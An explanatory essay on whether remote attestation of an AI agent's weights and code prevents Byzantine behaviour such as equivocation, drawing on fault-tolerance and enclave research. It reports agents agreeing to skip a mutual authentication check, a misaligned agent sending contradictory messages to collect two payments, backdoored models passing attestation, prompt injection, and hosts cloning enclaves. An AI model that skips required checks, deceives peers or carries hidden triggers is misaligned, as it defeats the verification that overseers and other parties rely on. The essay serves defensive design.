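# Whether attesting an AI agent's weights and code makes it a trusted component or leaves it Byzantine

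## What are Byzantine faults, trusted components and attestation?

A Byzantine fault is any deviation by one member of a distributed computer system from the behaviour its designers specified, including deliberate lies and collusion with other members. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which imagines generals camped around an enemy city who must agree on one battle plan by messenger while some of them are traitors. In practice, the problem arises when a service runs as several copies on separate machines so that it can survive the loss of some. *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Liskov, 2010) describes the usual method, state machine replication, in which every copy starts in the same state and executes the same requests in the same order, so the copies stay identical. The hard part is getting the copies to agree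 on the order. AI agents that vote on a plan or approve one another's actions form the same kind of group, and here too the question is how many members can be faulty before the group fails. Below, n is the number of members in a group and f is the largest number of faulty members it can withstand.

### Crash, omission and Byzantine faults

In *On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation*, Clement, Junqueira and colleagues define a crash fault as one after which a member executes no further steps. A member with an omission fault keeps running and never sends a false message, but it fails to send or receive some messages. A member with a Byzantine fault can behave in any way. It may stop, skip messages or send false ones, and it may still look healthy from outside. Liskov gives the example of a machine that appears to accept a request to change some data and then discards the data.

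The definition of a Byzantine fault does not specify its cause. Chun, Maniatis and colleagues (2007), in *Attested Append-Only Memory*, distinguish a well-meaning owner whose software a third party has compromised from an owner who instructs the machine to misbehave. A protocol that tolerates Byzantine faults handles both cases equally well. The cause matters when justifying the belief that no more than f members will fail. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, assume that members fail independently. For this to hold against malicious attackers, they say, each machine should run a different implementation of the code and the operating system, under a different administrator.

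### One member, two stories

Suppose that three members, A, B and C, must decide whether to release a payment. A is faulty. It sends "yes" to B and "no" to C. This is equivocation, the sending of conflicting statements to different peers where the protocol requires the same statement to all. (The last condition matters, since a member that sends each peer a different password is not equivocating.)

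B and C might try to compare what A told them. C reports to B that A said "no". B now has a "yes" from A and C's claim of a "no", which is the same evidence it would have if A were honest and C had made the claim up. B should follow A if A is honest, and since B cannot tell the two cases apart, it has to follow A in both. By the same reasoning, C has to follow the "no" it received, so the two correct members disagree. Lamport and colleagues give this argument and then warn readers against trusting informal reasoning of this kind, though the result is correct. Researchers generally assumed that three processors could tolerate a faulty one until *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, by Pease, Shostak and Lamport, proved otherwise.

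Adding a fourth member, D, solves this problem. B, C and D tell each other what A sent them, and each takes the majority of the three values, or a default if there is no majority. If A is the liar, the other three all have the same three values and so reach the same result. If A is honest and D is the liar, B still has two true copies and one false one.

If A signs its messages, C can forward the signed "no" to B as proof that A sent conflicting messages. Lamport and colleagues show that signed messages solve their problem for any number of traitors, but they assume that a general notices when a message fails to arrive. On an asynchronous network like the internet, B cannot distinguish a slow message from one that C never sent, and it cannot wait forever for C's evidence, because C may have crashed. Even with signatures, the number of members needed on such a network depends on how groups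 of voters overlap.

### Why 3f+1, and why sometimes 2f+1

Members of a replicated service act on a statement once a quorum, a large enough subset of the group, has backed it. If the service has n members and up to f of them may be faulty, the quorum size q cannot exceed n − f, because the faulty members may never answer and the rest must be able to carry on without them. Any two quorums share at least 2q − n members, so when q is n − f, its largest permitted value, they share at least n − 2f.

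If members can only crash, an overlap of one is enough, because a member that took part in an earlier decision and is still running will report it truthfully. Setting the overlap, n − 2f, to 1 gives n = 2f+1 and quorums of f+1. Liskov reaches the same number by following a single request. The f members that did not answer may be slow rather than crashed, so f of those that did answer may still crash. At least f+1 must therefore have processed the request for one to survive and pass it on.

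If members can be Byzantine, up to f of the members shared by two quorums may be faulty, so the quorums must share at least f+1 members to guarantee that one is correct. Two quorums of n − f members share at least n − 2f, and setting n − 2f = f+1 gives n = 3f+1 and quorums of 2f+1. The safety of PBFT, Castro and Liskov's protocol, depends on this overlap. Two conflicting requests could win the same place in the order only if a correct member voted for both, which correct members do not do.

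If the members are Byzantine in every respect except that they cannot equivocate, the group can return to n = 2f+1 with quorums of f+1. Any two quorums again share at least one member, which may be faulty. In an ordinary Byzantine group, that member could back "yes" in one quorum and "no" in the other, which would break agreement. A member that cannot equivocate can show both quorums only one vote, so they cannot back different statements even if the member they share is malicious.

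| What faulty members can do | Members n | Quorum | Smallest overlap | For f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash only | 2f+1 | f+1 | 1 | 3 members, quorums of 2 |
| Anything | 3f+1 | 2f+1 | f+1 | 4 members, quorums of 3 |
| Anything except equivocate | 2f+1 | f+1 | 1 | 3 members, quorums of 2 |

Suppose one member, A, is faulty (f = 1). In a group of four, a quorum needs three votes. If A, B and C back "yes", a quorum for "no" would need, say, A, C and D. C is correct and votes only once, so the two quorums cannot both form. In a group of three, two votes suffice, so A and B could back "yes" while A and C back "no". The only member in both quorums is A, which can vote both ways. *Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance using Trusted Execution Environment* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes this failure, in which A sends B and C different proposals, each with a matching vote, and both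 see a majority and execute. If A can issue only one statement for this decision, and it is "yes", then C receives either "yes" or nothing from A, so A can delay C but cannot make it decide differently from B.

Using 2f+1 members instead of 3f+1 saves f machines, which is one in four when f = 1 and three in ten when f = 3. Zhang and colleagues note that designs with 2f+1 members no longer guarantee a correct member in the overlap between quorums and need additional mechanisms to compensate, which in most earlier designs meant more messages or extra rounds.

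Neither threshold gives even partial protection against equivocation once the number of faulty members exceeds its limit. Chun and colleagues describe a four-member PBFT group in which two members are faulty and the two correct ones temporarily cannot reach each other. The faulty pair forms a quorum of three with each correct member in turn, and the two correct members commit different requests as the first in the order.

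### Trusted components

To rule out equivocation, designers give each member a trusted component, a part that they assume fails only by crashing, even when everything around it is Byzantine. *uBFT* (Aguilera, Murat and colleagues, 2022) calls this arrangement a compromise and says that the trusted part should ideally be as small as possible, because a small and simple part is less likely to contain bugs or security holes. The approach began with the attested append-only memory of Chun and colleagues (2007), a trusted log that a machine can extend but not rewrite. *TrInc* (Levin, Douceur and colleagues, 2009) then introduced a trusted counter.

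A trusted counter holds little more than a signing key and a number that only goes up. Suppose that Mallory's machine owes Alice and Bob the same statement. It hands the counter a hash of the message, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the message does. The counter moves from 6 to 7 and signs the hash together with both numbers. It will never bind 7 to any other message. If Mallory has sent Alice "yes" under number 7 and would like to send Bob "no", the "no" can carry number 8 at best. Bob has accepted everything up to 6, sees the gap, and waits for 7, and the only message 7 in existence is "yes". Alice and Bob therefore never accept different statements under the same number, and they need not exchange a word to make sure of it. Veronese, Correia and colleagues, in *Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, built replication protocols on a simple trusted service and so brought the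 group down from 3f+1 members to 2f+1. (The reduction also depends on signatures that still convince third parties when forwarded, as Clement and colleagues prove.)

The counter does not check the content of what it signs. If Mallory binds a false statement to number 7, Alice and Bob both receive it. This is a value fault, a false or harmful statement sent identically to everyone. Chun and colleagues say explicitly that their log permits such faults, because it makes a host give everyone the same answer, but that answer may be faulty in ways that nobody detects.

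A trusted component also cannot control its surroundings. Many designs place it in an enclave, a hardware-isolated area of a processor whose code and data the machine's operator cannot read or change. Everything outside the enclave belongs to the host, meaning the machine and its operator. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, a malicious host can drop, delay, replay, reorder or modify anything that passes in or out of the enclave, and can shut the enclave down at any time, but it cannot make the enclave produce a false result.

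### Remote attestation

Bob's reasoning about number 7 assumes that a genuine counter produced the signature, not a program imitating one. He needs a way to check this, because an enclave can run any program the host loads. In remote attestation, the hardware signs a report that identifies the program in the enclave for a remote verifier.

1. As the program loads, the hardware computes a cryptographic hash of it, the measurement. A program that differs by a single bit has a different measurement.
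2. The hardware puts the measurement into a report and signs it with a key that the host cannot extract. The report usually also contains a random number that the verifier has just supplied, so that the host cannot pass off an old report as a new one.
3. The verifier checks the signature and the certificate behind it. As *Secure Tera scale Data Crunching with a Small TCB* explains, the technology depends on a hardware root of trust that the manufacturer certifies, so anyone who relies on a report relies on the manufacturer too.
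4. The verifier compares the measurement with an expected value, which it has computed from its own copy of the program or obtained from a publisher it trusts. If they match, the enclave has loaded that program.

*Scalable Byzantine Consensus via Hardware-assisted Secret Sharing* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2016) argues that because remote verifiers can ascertain what a device is running, an enclave "can only crash but not be Byzantine". This inference seems fair for a trusted counter, because its program is short enough for someone to read or even prove correct. The matching hash shows only that this program is the one in the enclave, so confidence that it will count properly comes from the people who examined it.

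### AI agents and misalignment

An AI agent has many more parts than a counter. Its core is a model, whose weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training has adjusted and that determine how the model responds to an input. Inference code runs the weights to produce output. A surrounding program calls the model repeatedly and connects it to tools, such as a web browser or a payment system, through which its output has effects. The agent also has a prompt containing its instructions and usually a memory of earlier work. An attested agent is one whose weights and code remote attestation has measured and reported. This definition leaves open how much of the rest of the agent the report covers.

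An agent is misaligned if it pursues aims that conflict with those of the people or group it is meant to serve. A misaligned agent fits neither of the two causes of Byzantine behaviour that Chun and colleagues distinguish, because its owner may be well-meaning and its software may be intact.

Chun and colleagues also observed that putting an entire application, with its operating system and hardware, inside the trusted part would solve the problem trivially, but they dismissed the idea as totally impractical. Remote attestation of whole agents revives the idea. If every member can prove that it runs exactly the weights and code its peers expect, perhaps each counts as a trusted component, and 2f+1 of them are enough. But the expected weights may be those of a misaligned model, which could pass every check and still deceive its peers or collude against them, as a Byzantine member would.

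## What does attesting an agent's weights and code prove?

A trusted counter is one short program, so a single hash identifies it. An AI agent has several parts. One company trains the model, another writes the surrounding program, and a third may supply a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that customises the model. Most of these parts arrive after the enclave starts. Attesting an agent therefore takes a chain of measurements, and what the final report proves depends on which parts the chain covers and what measured each one.

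### Measuring a large model

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes a full chain of this kind in a system called Omega. Omega runs its agents on an AMD processor in a confidential virtual machine, an enclave large enough to hold an operating system. The model runs on an NVIDIA graphics processor (GPU) that protects its own memory in a similar way.

1. Before the virtual machine starts, the processor measures the first program in it, a small trusted monitor.
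2. The monitor loads the firmware, and the firmware loads the kernel with Omega's platform software. A virtual security chip inside the monitor records a hash of each, and start-up continues only if both match reference values stored in the monitor.
3. The platform software obtains an attestation report from the GPU, which covers its identity, its firmware version and its ability to protect memory. The two then set up an encrypted channel. Without this step, the host could read the weights in the GPU's memory.
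4. A user sends a random number. The platform asks the processor for a signed report that contains this number, a hash of the GPU's report and a hash of a public key that the platform has just generated. One signature now covers the processor and the GPU together.
5. When someone first calls the agent, the platform fetches the agent's code, the model, any adapters and the usage policy from a registry. It hashes each of them and keeps the hashes in protected memory.
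6. After each task, the platform hashes the input, the user's policy and the result, and returns these together with the stored hashes.

The weights enter the chain only at step 5, where they are hashed by software rather than by the processor. A verifier has reason to believe the hash because the processor attests to the monitor, the monitor to the platform software, and the platform software to the weights. If an attacker compromises an earlier link, the platform can report the expected hash and run something else.

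Hashing a model also takes time. Bodea and colleagues measured 15.6 seconds for the model, 8.3 for the platform and 1.6 for the agent, compared with about 0.2 for a task's input and output. Omega therefore reuses the stored hashes, which describe the weights as they were at loading. After that, the enclave's isolation has to keep the weights unchanged.

The same researchers used an automated theorem prover to show that if a user accepts the final report, a genuine Omega instance computed the result with the requested model and code. The proof assumes that the attestation hardware works. Their prototype did not isolate the monitor from the rest of the software, and they tested it without the measured start-up of steps 1 and 2. Nobody has yet reported running the complete chain.

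### Binding a key to the report

A genuine report does not show who sent a particular message. A dishonest host could obtain one from an honest machine and present it as its own. In *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation*, a draft for the internet standards body IETF, Mihalcea (2026) therefore asks for a cryptographic link between the report and the connection that carries it. Mihalcea cites CVE-2026-33697, a serious vulnerability from 2026, as an example of what attackers can do without this link. In Omega, the public key from step 4 provides the link. The matching private key stays inside the enclave, so anyone who completes a key exchange using the public key is talking to the software described in the report.

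A key exchange gives the two sides a shared secret, which is enough for one user talking to one agent but not for a group of voters. If B holds a message that A authenticated with their shared secret, B cannot use it to convince C, because B could have written the message itself. The reduction to 2f+1 members requires that a recipient can prove to others who sent a message, so each agent needs a signing key. The enclave generates a signing key pair, the hardware puts a hash of the public key into the same slot in the report, and the agent signs everything it sends. Its peers check the report once and then check only the signatures, and any of them can forward a signed message along with the report.

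Such a signature is evidence about the model only if two conditions hold. First, the private key must be unable to leave the enclave. Mihalcea lists giving the other side of a connection evidence of this as a separate use case, and notes that evidence from the day a certificate was issued does not show that the key has stayed protected since. Second, the program around the model must refuse to sign text supplied by the host. Otherwise the signature proves only that the message passed through the enclave, not that the model produced it.

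The hash of the weights also doesn't identify a single agent. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that anyone with the weights can run many copies at once, all with the same model-level identity. Separate keys can distinguish the copies. The next section discusses equivocation, including what a host gains by starting several copies or rewinding one.

### What the verifier must already know

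To use a report, the verifier needs an expected hash and a reason to trust whatever that hash names.

For a model with public weights, the verifier can download the file, compute the hash and test the model on its own machine. For closed weights, only the developer and those it gives access can do this. The developer may publish a model card, which describes the training data, intended use and test results. Otsuka and colleagues observe that a model card gives no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one it describes. The developer could sign a statement linking the card to the hash, but an outsider would still be relying on the developer's word.

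Without such a statement, the hash of a closed model shows an outsider only that the model is the same as before. If an outsider tested the model in March and the report in June contains the same hash, the test results still apply to those weights. Members of a group can also see whether they all run the same model.

Two hashes either match or they don't, so a quantized copy, whose weights the operator has rounded to fewer bits to save memory, fails the check just as an entirely different model would. The group therefore has to list in advance the versions and adapters it accepts, and revise the list at every update.

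The second requirement, a reason to trust whatever the hash identifies, is harder to meet. Bodea and colleagues list model attestation as their defence against backdoors (hidden behaviours that a chosen input triggers) planted by a model's provider. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of hardware protection for agents, in effect disagrees, noting that a model poisoned during training will attest correctly and run faithfully. The survey's position is stronger. Attestation catches a backdoor inserted after the verifier has fixed the expected hash, but if the provider planted it earlier, the expected hash is that of the backdoored model, which therefore passes the check.

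Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, say that attesting code attests behaviour only where the code fixes in advance what the machine will do, which is not the case for agents. They also say that a signature on an agent's tool is only as good as the evaluation the signer did beforehand. The same seems true of weights. Nobody can read a model's weights the way people can read a counter's program, so confidence in an expected hash has to come from testing the model or knowing how its developer trained it.

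### What usually goes unmeasured

Mihalcea notes, in defining an agent, that its choice of model, tools and prompt can change while its program image stays the same. Several parts commonly fall outside the measurement:

- The prompt often arrives as configuration after launch. A platform can hash the fixed instructions, but each task brings new text.
- Memory changes as the agent works. Omega encrypts its agents' long-term memory and numbers the entries with a trusted counter, so that the host can neither edit them nor restore an old version unnoticed. An agent that has stored a falsehood will still read it back intact.
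- Retrieved text comes from outside. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, give the example of a weather report: an enclave can establish that the report came from a particular website, but not that it is raining.
- Tools may run on other people's machines, or the agent may load them halfway through a task. Kurtz and Krawiecka suggest fixing the set of tools at the start and including it in the first measurement, an idea that they label speculative. Even then, they warn, an agent might combine several harmless tools into a way of leaking data.
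- A model that the agent reaches over an outside company's API (a service that returns only answers) is not in the enclave at all. The report covers the program that sends the question, and the company could change the model behind the answers at any time.

In the sample application that Bodea and colleagues give for Omega, a coordinating agent receives a request for a financial analysis and prompts the model for the next step. It then calls a market data tool or a second agent, appends the reply to a running text, and sends the whole text back to the model for the next decision. After a dozen rounds, the weights and code still have the same hashes as at launch, but outside parties may have written much of the text the model is acting on.

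Forough and colleagues explain why this matters more for agents than for ordinary cloud services. An ordinary service keeps its data separate from the code that decides what it does, whereas an agent's model decides what to do based on the text it has read, so a malicious document can redirect the agent without altering any code. They cite EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit in which a single email could make Microsoft Copilot leak sensitive data without any action by the user. Such an email doesn't change the weights or the program, so a fresh measurement of both would still have matched.

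Attesting more often helps with changes that the measurement can detect. Mihalcea proposes that an agent produce new evidence just before a high-impact action such as a payment, covering its current permissions and enabled capabilities. Something can still change between the measurement and the action, and Mihalcea acknowledges in the draft that frequent attestation narrows this gap but cannot close it.

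### Who takes the measurement

Some designs do measure the prompt and the tools, but give up something else. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) presents a system for agents that work across organisations. Before an agent runs, ATI compares its model, its search tool's code (by module and function name) and a hash of its system prompt with the approved versions. It also checks certificates and permissions.

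ATI was tested in a simulated federation with 14 kinds of attack and five models. Without these comparisons, nothing stopped an attacker from swapping the model, because the substitute, GPT-3.5-Turbo, did the job it was given. With them, ATI stopped every swap, and the share of tampered prompts it stopped rose from 27% to 100%. The figure for prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in data that the agent reads, stayed at about 52% with every protection in place, as one would expect if the approved model and prompt are intact and only the data is hostile.

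These figures do not show how ATI would perform against a host that falsifies its measurements. In the simulation, the comparisons ran in the same process as the agents and produced no signed report. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge this and add that a signature would have served no purpose, since no untrusted party was taking the measurement. The model check also cannot have been a hash of the weights in every case, because the agents included GPT-4o-mini, whose weights OpenAI does not release. Nguyen and Husain's separately published software package does use signed reports, but the calling agent's own host generates them and could falsify them if compromised. The expected values also come from the caller's own organisation.

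| | Omega | ATI, simulation | ATI, published package |
|---|---|---|---|
| What takes the measurement | The processor, then software it has measured | The checking program itself | The calling agent's host |
| Model check | Hash of the weights | Comparison with the approved model | Host's report against the approved model |
| Signed report | Yes, rooted in the processor | No | Yes, but without a hardware root |
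| Could a lying host pass with another model? | Only by breaking the hardware or an earlier link | Not tested | Yes |

The last row matters most for a group that has to survive Byzantine members, because a faulty member's host is the party most likely to lie. ATI can detect an outsider tampering with an honest organisation's agent, but it cannot show one organisation that another is running what it claims. Omega could do this in principle, and Kurtz and Krawiecka treat its Trusted Agent Platform (the layer that holds the platform software) as evidence that hardware attestation already applies to groups of agents. Forough and colleagues credit Omega with protecting the execution of measured code, but rate it as only partly able to show where a result came from and how fresh it is, and they find no established framework that secures an agent from end to end.

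At the receiving end, ordinary code outside the model also has to verify the report, because the report protects nobody if the model may decide whether to check it. Kurtz and Krawiecka recount an experiment by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues in which two agents were told to authenticate each other. In one run, the agents agreed to skip the check in one direction, apparently because the models treated the rule as negotiable.

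### Detecting a swapped model from its answers

When the model sits behind an outside API, a user can still examine its answers, and there is some reason to do so. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), Gao and colleagues found in 2024 that a third of the audited services offering Llama, Meta's family of open models, deviated from the reference weights.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tried several such tests against a provider that is actively cheating. Earlier work had trained classifiers to tell different models apart by their writing, with about 98% accuracy. When Cai and colleagues used this method to separate four models from their own quantized copies, accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as guessing. Asking the model what it is was also unreliable, because models usually give their family name correctly but not their size or precision, and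 a hidden instruction to claim another identity often succeeded. Statistically comparing many answers with those of the genuine model usually missed the quantized copies of smaller models. A provider can also recognise likely test questions and route only those to the genuine model.

Methods have improved since then. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tests for model substitution while allowing for the undocumented sampling settings and default prompts that honest providers use. These shift all the answers together, while a provider that diverts one request in ten to a cheaper model produces a few outliers. The test runs the claimed model locally, computes how surprising each answer is under that model, corrects for the common shift and counts the outliers. With 200 requests and less than 16 cents in API charges, it caught a 10% substitution at least 69% of the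 time in 13 of 16 test conditions, and it wrongly flagged honest services in at most 6.9% of audits. It failed completely in one condition, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform.

*API-TAIL* requires the weights of the claimed model, so it can't be used on closed models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) instead compares a service with a reference service that is supposed to offer the same model, and its tests include Claude and GPT models. The user then has to trust the reference, and learns only whether the two services behave alike. An outsider who holds the hash of a closed model is in much the same position.

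Such tests give a probability about a batch of answers. A peer cannot use them to check whether the approved model produced a vote that has just arrived, but it can do so with a signature bound to an attestation report. Unlike attestation, the tests do not depend on the hardware.

### If the hardware fails

The whole chain depends on the processor's signature. Bodea and colleagues assume that the hardware works and exclude physical attacks, which is reasonable for a customer who trusts the cloud company's building but not its software. In a Byzantine group, the operator of a faulty member may own the machine and can open the case. Three attacks published in 2025, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, exploit this access by placing an inexpensive circuit board between the processor and its memory. WireTap and TEE.fail extracted attestation keys from Intel processors. With such a key, an attacker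 can sign a report that contains the expected hashes, any random number a verifier sends and a public key of the attacker's choice. The attacker can then run a different model, or none, and sign any message as the approved agent. Its peers would find nothing wrong with the report or the signatures. Tests of its answers might still expose it if they differ from those of the model it claims to be.

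## Does attestation stop an agent from telling its peers different things?

Even when the hardware works and attestation confirms the expected weights and code, an agent can tell one peer "yes" and another "no", sometimes without any fault in the model. A group that must tolerate f faulty members with only 2f+1 in total has to prevent this, and attesting the weights does little to help.

Suppose a selling agent has one van to sell and two buyers, B and C. The protocol lets the seller haggle with each buyer in private, but once the seller accepts a bid, it must send both buyers the same message announcing the winner. If B receives "sold to B" and C receives "sold to C", both pay for the same van.

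### A definition of non-equivocation

To rule out equivocation, Clement and colleagues give the protocol designer a test, written valid_p(k, m), which is true if member p generated the message m and the key k validates it. (This key is only a whole number that serves as a label, not a cryptographic key.) Non-equivocation is the guarantee that

valid_p(k, m) and valid_p(k, m′) together imply m = m′.

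A key k can validate only one message from a given sender. With a trusted counter, k is the number the counter binds to the message.

The guarantee against conflicting messages covers only messages with the same key. A seller can validate "sold to B" under key 7 and "sold to C" under key 8 without violating it, so the protocol also needs a rule about which key each statement must use. An attestation report on the seller's weights and code contains neither the key nor the message.

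### Where contradictory messages come from

Contradictory announcements can come from an attested seller in three ways, and each has its own remedy.

| Source of the contradiction | What happens in the sale | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The host alters a message after it leaves the enclave | The agent announces "sold to B" to both buyers, and the host changes C's copy to "sold to C" | The agent signs inside the enclave |
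| The host runs two copies of the agent, or rewinds one | Each copy sees one buyer's bid and accepts it | A signing key tied to one instance, with a counter that survives restarts |
| The agent writes different things to different peers | The agent accepts both bids and tells each buyer that it has won | Each statement to the group takes one counter value |

The group needs all three remedies, because a host or agent that finds one route closed can use another.

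### Altered messages

The host can alter an unsigned announcement, but if the seller signs the announcement with the enclave's private key, any altered copy will fail C's signature check.

The signed announcement has to name the van as well as say "sold to C". Otherwise, if the seller sold C a different van last week, the host could resend that announcement. Madsen (2023), in *Securing Distributed Business Process Model Execution*, reports a similar gap in a design Madsen had earlier published with colleagues, where all the enclaves authenticated their messages with one shared secret. A faulty member could resend an old message, or another member's, and it would pass the check. Madsen suggests using separate signing keys, or having the recipient supply a random number for each message, which adds two steps to every exchange. A counter value also exposes old messages, because a buyer accepts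 each value only once.

Signing shows who sent a message, but an agent can sign two contradictory messages. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system in which every agent has its own signing key. The paper's list of possible attacks still includes the "fork attack", in which an agent sends different values to different agents.

### Copied and rewound agents

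An enclave loses its memory when it stops, so many programs save their state to disk as they go. They encrypt it with a key that only the same program on the same machine can obtain. Let s₀ be the state in which the van is unsold, and let f be the function that takes the current state and a new bid and gives the next state. If B bids first, the seller moves to s₁ = f(s₀, B's bid), in which it has sold the van to B. When C bids, it moves to s₂ = f(s₁, C's bid), in which it has turned C down. Wilde, Gruel and colleagues (2024), in *The Forking Way*, describe two ways for a host to break such a sequence:

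- **Rewinding.** The host stops the enclave after s₁, restarts it and hands it the saved file for s₀. The encryption proves that the file is genuine, but not that it is the latest. C's bid now reaches a seller that still has a van, and the seller accepts it.
- **Copying.** The host starts a second enclave with the same program on the same machine and gives both of them s₀. It sends B's bid to one and C's bid to the other, and each accepts the bid it sees.

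In both cases the model responded correctly to the bids it had seen. Clement and colleagues describe such messages as the outputs of two forks, each corresponding to a correct execution, and note that protocols designed for crash faults may not handle them. A well-behaved model can therefore equivocate if its host is malicious, and testing the weights would not reveal the problem.

Attestation does not reveal that the host is running a second copy of an enclave, because both copies have the same measurement and run on the same machine. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel acknowledges this limitation in SGX, its enclave technology. The second copy can also read whatever the first saved to disk, which may include its signing key. SGX does prevent the host from duplicating a running enclave's memory or opening its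 saved state on a different machine.

Designers often overlook the risk that a host will run two copies of the same program at once. Briongos and colleagues examined 72 applications built on SGX and found 14 vulnerable to this attack, including three that already used a counter to guard against rewinding. *No Forking Way* (2023) explains that a counter may not help because the host can start both copies from the same valid state and feed them different inputs before the next state update. Wilde and colleagues found attacks of this kind on three blockchains in use. On one of them, Phala, an operator could run two instances with the same code and address and choose which one answered a client.

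All of these were conventional programs. Language models may be more vulnerable because they usually choose their words partly at random. Wilde and colleagues point out that the host of a program with random output can run several copies and forward the output it prefers. Their examples are lotteries, but the same attack would work on the seller. The host could show ten copies the same two bids, then send B an acceptance from one copy and C an acceptance from another.

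The group can stop copying by tying the signing key to one instance. Each enclave generates a new key pair when it starts and keeps the private key only in memory, so two copies have different keys. The group lists one public key per member and ignores messages signed with any other. Wilde and colleagues warn that somebody has to manage this list, registering each new key and removing the old one after a crash. If the group listed every key that came with a valid report, the host could turn two copies into two members, which would be worse than equivocation. Wilde and colleagues found that an operator on the Ten blockchain could start extra enclaves to improve its chances in the election of the next proposer.

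An agent that loses its key at every restart has to rejoin the group each time. If it saves the key instead, the host can restart it with an old state and the same key, so the agent also needs a record of its progress that survives restarts and that the host cannot change. A counter value saved to disk is not enough because, as Liu and colleagues describe, the host can make the enclave save two successive values, with a reboot after each, and then discard the second. They solve this by advancing a hardware counter whenever the enclave records its state and storing the new hardware value in the same file, so that the enclave can detect an outdated file. The host can still disable the member with an unscheduled reboot, but it cannot make it equivocate.

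Hardware counters are slow. Liu and colleagues report 80 to 250 milliseconds per increment on SGX, so they avoid using the hardware counter for every message. That delay would be serious for a database but is probably tolerable for an agent whose model takes several seconds to write a message. A counter in the enclave's own memory is much faster, but as *Making Speculative BFT Resilient with Trusted Monotonic Counters* (2019) notes, it does not persist.

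An accidental crash can also leave the saved state and the counter mismatched, because saving the state and advancing the counter are separate operations and the machine may stop between them. According to *Chimera* (2026), a recovering member cannot tell such a crash from a deliberate rewind. If it refuses to resume, the group loses an honest member, and if it resumes anyway, a malicious host can exploit that.

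Hardware counters are also hard to obtain. Wilde and colleagues say most platforms no longer support them, and Briongos and colleagues say SGX has none in the cloud. Some designs instead keep the count in a set of enclaves on other machines, but *No Forking Way* warns that a host may be able to copy those enclaves while the set is starting up.

### Contradictions the agent writes itself

Now suppose the host is honest and runs a single instance. The agent's code gives the model a tool for sending messages, and the model uses it to send "sold to B" to B and "sold to C" to C. Both signatures are valid, and the attestation report is accurate because the measured code permits this. The model may be misaligned and trying to collect two payments, or it may have lost track of what it told B. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) classes sending inconsistent information to different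 neighbours as adversarial behaviour, separate from honest error, but adds that other agents cannot tell error from manipulation.

*Vivisecting the Dissection* (Bessani, Correia and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between detecting equivocation and preventing it. To detect it, a trusted component numbers all of a member's statements without gaps, and the peers collect every statement and check for contradictions. Suppose a seller's statements "sold to B" and "sold to C" are about the same item and have numbers 47 and 55. If the seller withholds 47 from C, C stops at 46 and never processes 55. If the seller sends C both, C finds the contradiction and ignores the seller from then on. In both cases, C doesn't accept "sold to C".

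To prevent equivocation, the protocol fixes in advance which identifier each statement must carry, such as "seller, lot 12, winner". The identifier corresponds to k in the formal definition, and the trusted component signs at most one statement per identifier. B can then accept the announcement as soon as it arrives, without having seen the seller's other statements. The component must implement the rule for forming identifiers, which makes it more complicated, but Bessani and colleagues say the addition can be very modest.

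With either method, the seller must have only one counter for statements to the group. If it had a separate counter for each buyer, it could number both announcements 7.

The program around the model can enforce the rule, for instance by giving the model a single announcement tool that sends the same text to everyone. Attestation lets the buyers check the program's measurement and confirm that the program contains the rule. The hash of the weights does not help them confirm this.

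### Attested weights are neither sufficient nor necessary

Attesting an agent's weights does not stop it from telling its peers different things. Even when the approved model is running in a genuine enclave, its host can copy it or the model can contradict itself. A trusted counter can prevent such equivocation, even by an agent that nobody has attested.

*Classifying Trusted Hardware via Unidirectional Communication* (Ben-David and Nayak, 2021) reduces the counter of Levin and colleagues to two functions, one that signs a message under a new, higher number and one that checks the result. Neither function depends on how the member produced the message, so the buyers would have the same protection if the seller were a closed model behind an outside company's API or a person at a keyboard.

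Copying the model then does not help the host equivocate. If ten copies of the seller share one counter, and the protocol fixes the number for each announcement, the host can still choose which copy's answer to submit, but only one answer gets the number. The buyers need to know that the counter is genuine and that the host cannot copy or rewind it, so protections against copying and rewinding have to cover the counter, which is a far smaller program than the agent. Attested weights give the buyers evidence of which model is running, which may matter to them for other reasons.

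### Silence and selective delivery

A seller that cannot send two different announcements can still send one announcement to B and nothing to C. Whether this counts as equivocation depends on the definition. In a 2020 paper that forms a chapter of the thesis, Madsen and Søren Debois distinguish strong from weak non-equivocation. Let m_B and m_C be what B and C receive from the seller in a given round, where ⊥ means that a buyer receives nothing.

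- **Strong non-equivocation:** m_B = m_C in every case. If one buyer receives nothing, so does the other.
- **Weak non-equivocation:** if neither m_B nor m_C is ⊥, then m_B = m_C.

Madsen and Debois say that trusted counters and logs provide at best the weak guarantee, because a faulty member still decides whom to send its messages to. The strong guarantee has to come from the channel, such as a broadcast channel that delivers every message to everyone on it. The two guarantees also lead to different limits on the number of faulty members.

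Madsen warns against treating selective silence as an ordinary omission fault. A member with an omission fault withholds a message the protocol prescribes. Under weak non-equivocation, a member also chooses what its messages say, so the one announcement the seller sends to B may be false.

Even under strong non-equivocation, an agent can withhold a message from everyone. In Madsen's example, two parties, A and B, compete for a valuable step in a shared process, and B cannot act until A reports an earlier move. A reports it to nobody and takes the valuable step itself.

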